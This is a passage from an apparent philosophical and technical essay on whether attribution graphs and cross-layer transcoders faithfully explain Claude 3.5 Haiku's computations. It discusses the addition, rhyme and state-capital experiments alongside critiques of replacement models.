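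The researchers then intervened in Haiku itself. They set the activations of one group of features at a time to the negative of their original values and put the altered contributions into Haiku's feed-forward outputs. Suppressing the features for a final 6 shut down the last-digit route but left the rough-size route mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features for the two numbers did not affect the last-digit route. These results are good evidence for two separable routes, but weaker evidence that the graph has captured exactly how the routes combine.

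### From the graph to the replacement model

Structural theories of causation support this inference best. The local replacement model is a structural causal model in which every feature has an equation and the error nodes are exogenous variables, so its equations determine what any intervention on it would do.

The edges alone are not enough to predict what removing a feature will do, because they measure contributions, not effects. Suppose two features each contribute 3 to a third, which passes on its total input only if that input exceeds a threshold. The edges are the same whether the threshold is 1 or 4, but removing one contributor lowers the third feature's activation from 6 to 3 if the threshold is 1, and from 6 to 0 if it is 4.

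An edge is closer to what Hall calls production. In an ordinary transformer, researchers can divide a logit into contributions from each component, but only at the last step. Freezing attention lets them do the same for every feature in the local replacement model. But the graph then leaves out any effect that works by changing attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why a head attended there. An attribution graph would also miss the main effect of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit, which is to change where later heads attend.

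The graph also omits inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. An answer about Michael Jordan depends on this suppression, which is another case of dependence without production, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph unless a researcher suspects their role and adds them.

Error nodes can hide nearly all of a computation. When a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused. They measure this problem with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The score was 0.61 in one of their example graphs for the 18-layer model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library for building such graphs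 and reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From the replacement model to Haiku

A perfect replacement score would show that the substitute needs no error nodes, but not that it works the way Haiku does. Interventions are better evidence because they change Haiku's own activations, and researchers measure the effect on Haiku's output. An interventionist can therefore accept "changing these activations alters the last digit" as a causal claim about Haiku, even if the features exist only in the transcoder.

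However, some results that appear to confirm the graph are guaranteed. Suppose the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the answer. The researchers inject a weaker A and hold the feed-forward outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. If B reads the residual stream within that range, its response follows from the same fixed weights that determined the edge from A to B, so it must match the graph. Only the later effects on C and the answer can show that the graph is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important check.

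The interventions are also crude. The researchers typically alter whole groups of features, and they try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. To make Haiku give a synonym where the prompt asked for an antonym, they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, which adds to the worry that interventions put the model in unnatural states.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and compared each feature's predicted influence on later features with the measured effect, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In another, they disturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes in internal state, which comes close to a test of causal abstraction. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction.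 The agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes, so the graph's short steps are more trustworthy than its long chains. Errors also build up in vision models, where *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only the late layers did little harm but replacing all of them degraded performance.

### Same outputs, different workings

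A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the absolute value of a number to show how a transcoder can diverge from the layer it replaces. The original layer can compute the absolute value with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. A transcoder could instead memorise the answer for each number in its training data, with one feature that writes 3 whenever x is close to 3. Both output 3 when x is 3, but if we raise x to 3.1, the original outputs 3.1 and the transcoder still outputs 3.

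Cross-layer transcoders can match a network's behaviour while skipping steps in its computation. Suppose layer 1 of a network computes P from the input, and layer 2 computes Q from P. A cross-layer feature can read the input at layer 1 and write both P and Q, so the graph has no arrow from P to Q. Erasing P between the layers would change Q in the original network but not in the substitute. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose workings were known, the transcoder replaced circuits of several steps with sums of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. The penalty on active features can encourage this, because a shortcut may need fewer of them.

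Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible example in their graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each imitate one layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but if the original model has that chain of reinforcement, the graph leaves it out.

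A more systematic test is to compare how a transcoder and the layer it imitates respond to tiny changes in their input. A layer's Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original layers. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the similarity was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of it came from features that closely copy a single neuron, which also scored about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

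Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When the transcoders had a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close counterpart in the other transcoder, and about half of those were copies of neurons. A feature that doesn't reappear when the training is repeated is a poor candidate for a part of the original model.

Neurons may make a better substitute than researchers had thought. Ameisen and colleagues had found them worse than transcoders on every measure. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained one linear correction to their combined output, the resulting model predicted the original's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transcoder features that matter for addition also turned out to be copies of neurons, and ablating their contributions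 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so a mechanist can point to actual parts of that model.

Transcoders still pick out some phrases that single neurons don't. For 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that was most active on the phrase itself, but they found such a neuron for almost none. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes, and they ran it mainly on transcoders that imitate one layer at a time, not on the one built for Haiku. The test gives reason to doubt many transcoder features, but it doesn't refute the account of how Haiku adds.

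High agreement in outputs can't settle such doubts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that a poor replacement can't explain why a circuit was missing at that size. But a replacement could reach that score and still lack a circuit the original has. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), where the true features were known, a transcoder reproduced its target with an error of 0.01, yet the vectors its features wrote had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones.

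Agreement on unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence, but as the researcher Georg Lange points out, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to penalise differences between the two Jacobians during training. This would catch the memorised absolute values, but it compares only the inputs and outputs of the imitated part, so it would not distinguish two methods that compute the same overall function.

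### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Each graph describes a single prompt, because its error nodes and attention patterns are specific to that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and say they selected them from their successes. Under a counterfactual theory, one prompt is enough to support a claim about what caused one output. In Rubin's framework, estimating how often a mechanism operates would require a representative sample of prompts, and a selection of successes is not representative. An interventionist would ask how far the causal relation stays invariant when the prompt changes.

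There is good evidence that parts of the addition circuit are used well beyond "36+59", in texts that nobody had chosen as addition problems. The same "6 and 9" feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so ended at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, and the model seems to have worked out the year from the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku changed the year to 1998.

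The evidence is more mixed for rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. This shows that such features can steer a line, but not that Haiku normally uses them. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Haiku didn't plan or the transcoder lacked the right features.

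*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a check that doesn't rely on a transcoder. A tool translates an activation into English and then rebuilds the activation from that description. At the line break, the description mentioned ending on "rabbit". Researchers changed this to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This supports the claim that the state at the line break affects the rhyme, although the rebuilt activations also come from a substitute.

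A shared label can also make a mechanism look more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would contain different features on different prompts, so finding it in two graphs doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

### Are all scientific models substitutes?

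A defender of replacement models can say that no scientific model duplicates its target. Biologists study mice to learn about people, and engineers test small copies of aircraft in wind tunnels. On this view, a model should be judged by whether the interventions it predicts work on the target. In one case, Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the attribution graph included features for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

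Šekrst and Geld also compare the replacement model to a model organism, but to draw attention to the assumption of similarity, which scientists seldom test. They accept that the Dallas experiment is partly independent of the substitute, because Haiku itself gave the answer. A substitute that badly misrepresented Haiku would tend to predict effects that don't occur. They think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features that the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder.

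Mice are in one respect a better guide to people than a transcoder is to Haiku, because mice and people share ancestors, which is a reason to expect similar organs even before anyone runs an experiment. A transcoder resembles Haiku only because training made its outputs similar. Training requires it to match the output of every feed-forward layer, not just the final answer. This excludes some rival mechanisms, but cross-layer features can still skip steps that Haiku performs.

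Unlike biologists, researchers who study networks can repeat any intervention on the target itself, so the defence succeeds for the predictions they have tested. "Sacramento" is good evidence that Haiku's answer passes through a state that stands for Texas, but it is little evidence of how many steps lead to that state or which parts carry them out. To support the finer claims in a graph, researchers would have to predict the size of an effect and the layer where it appears before running the experiment. They could also build a second substitute from neurons and look for interventions where the two substitutes predict different results.
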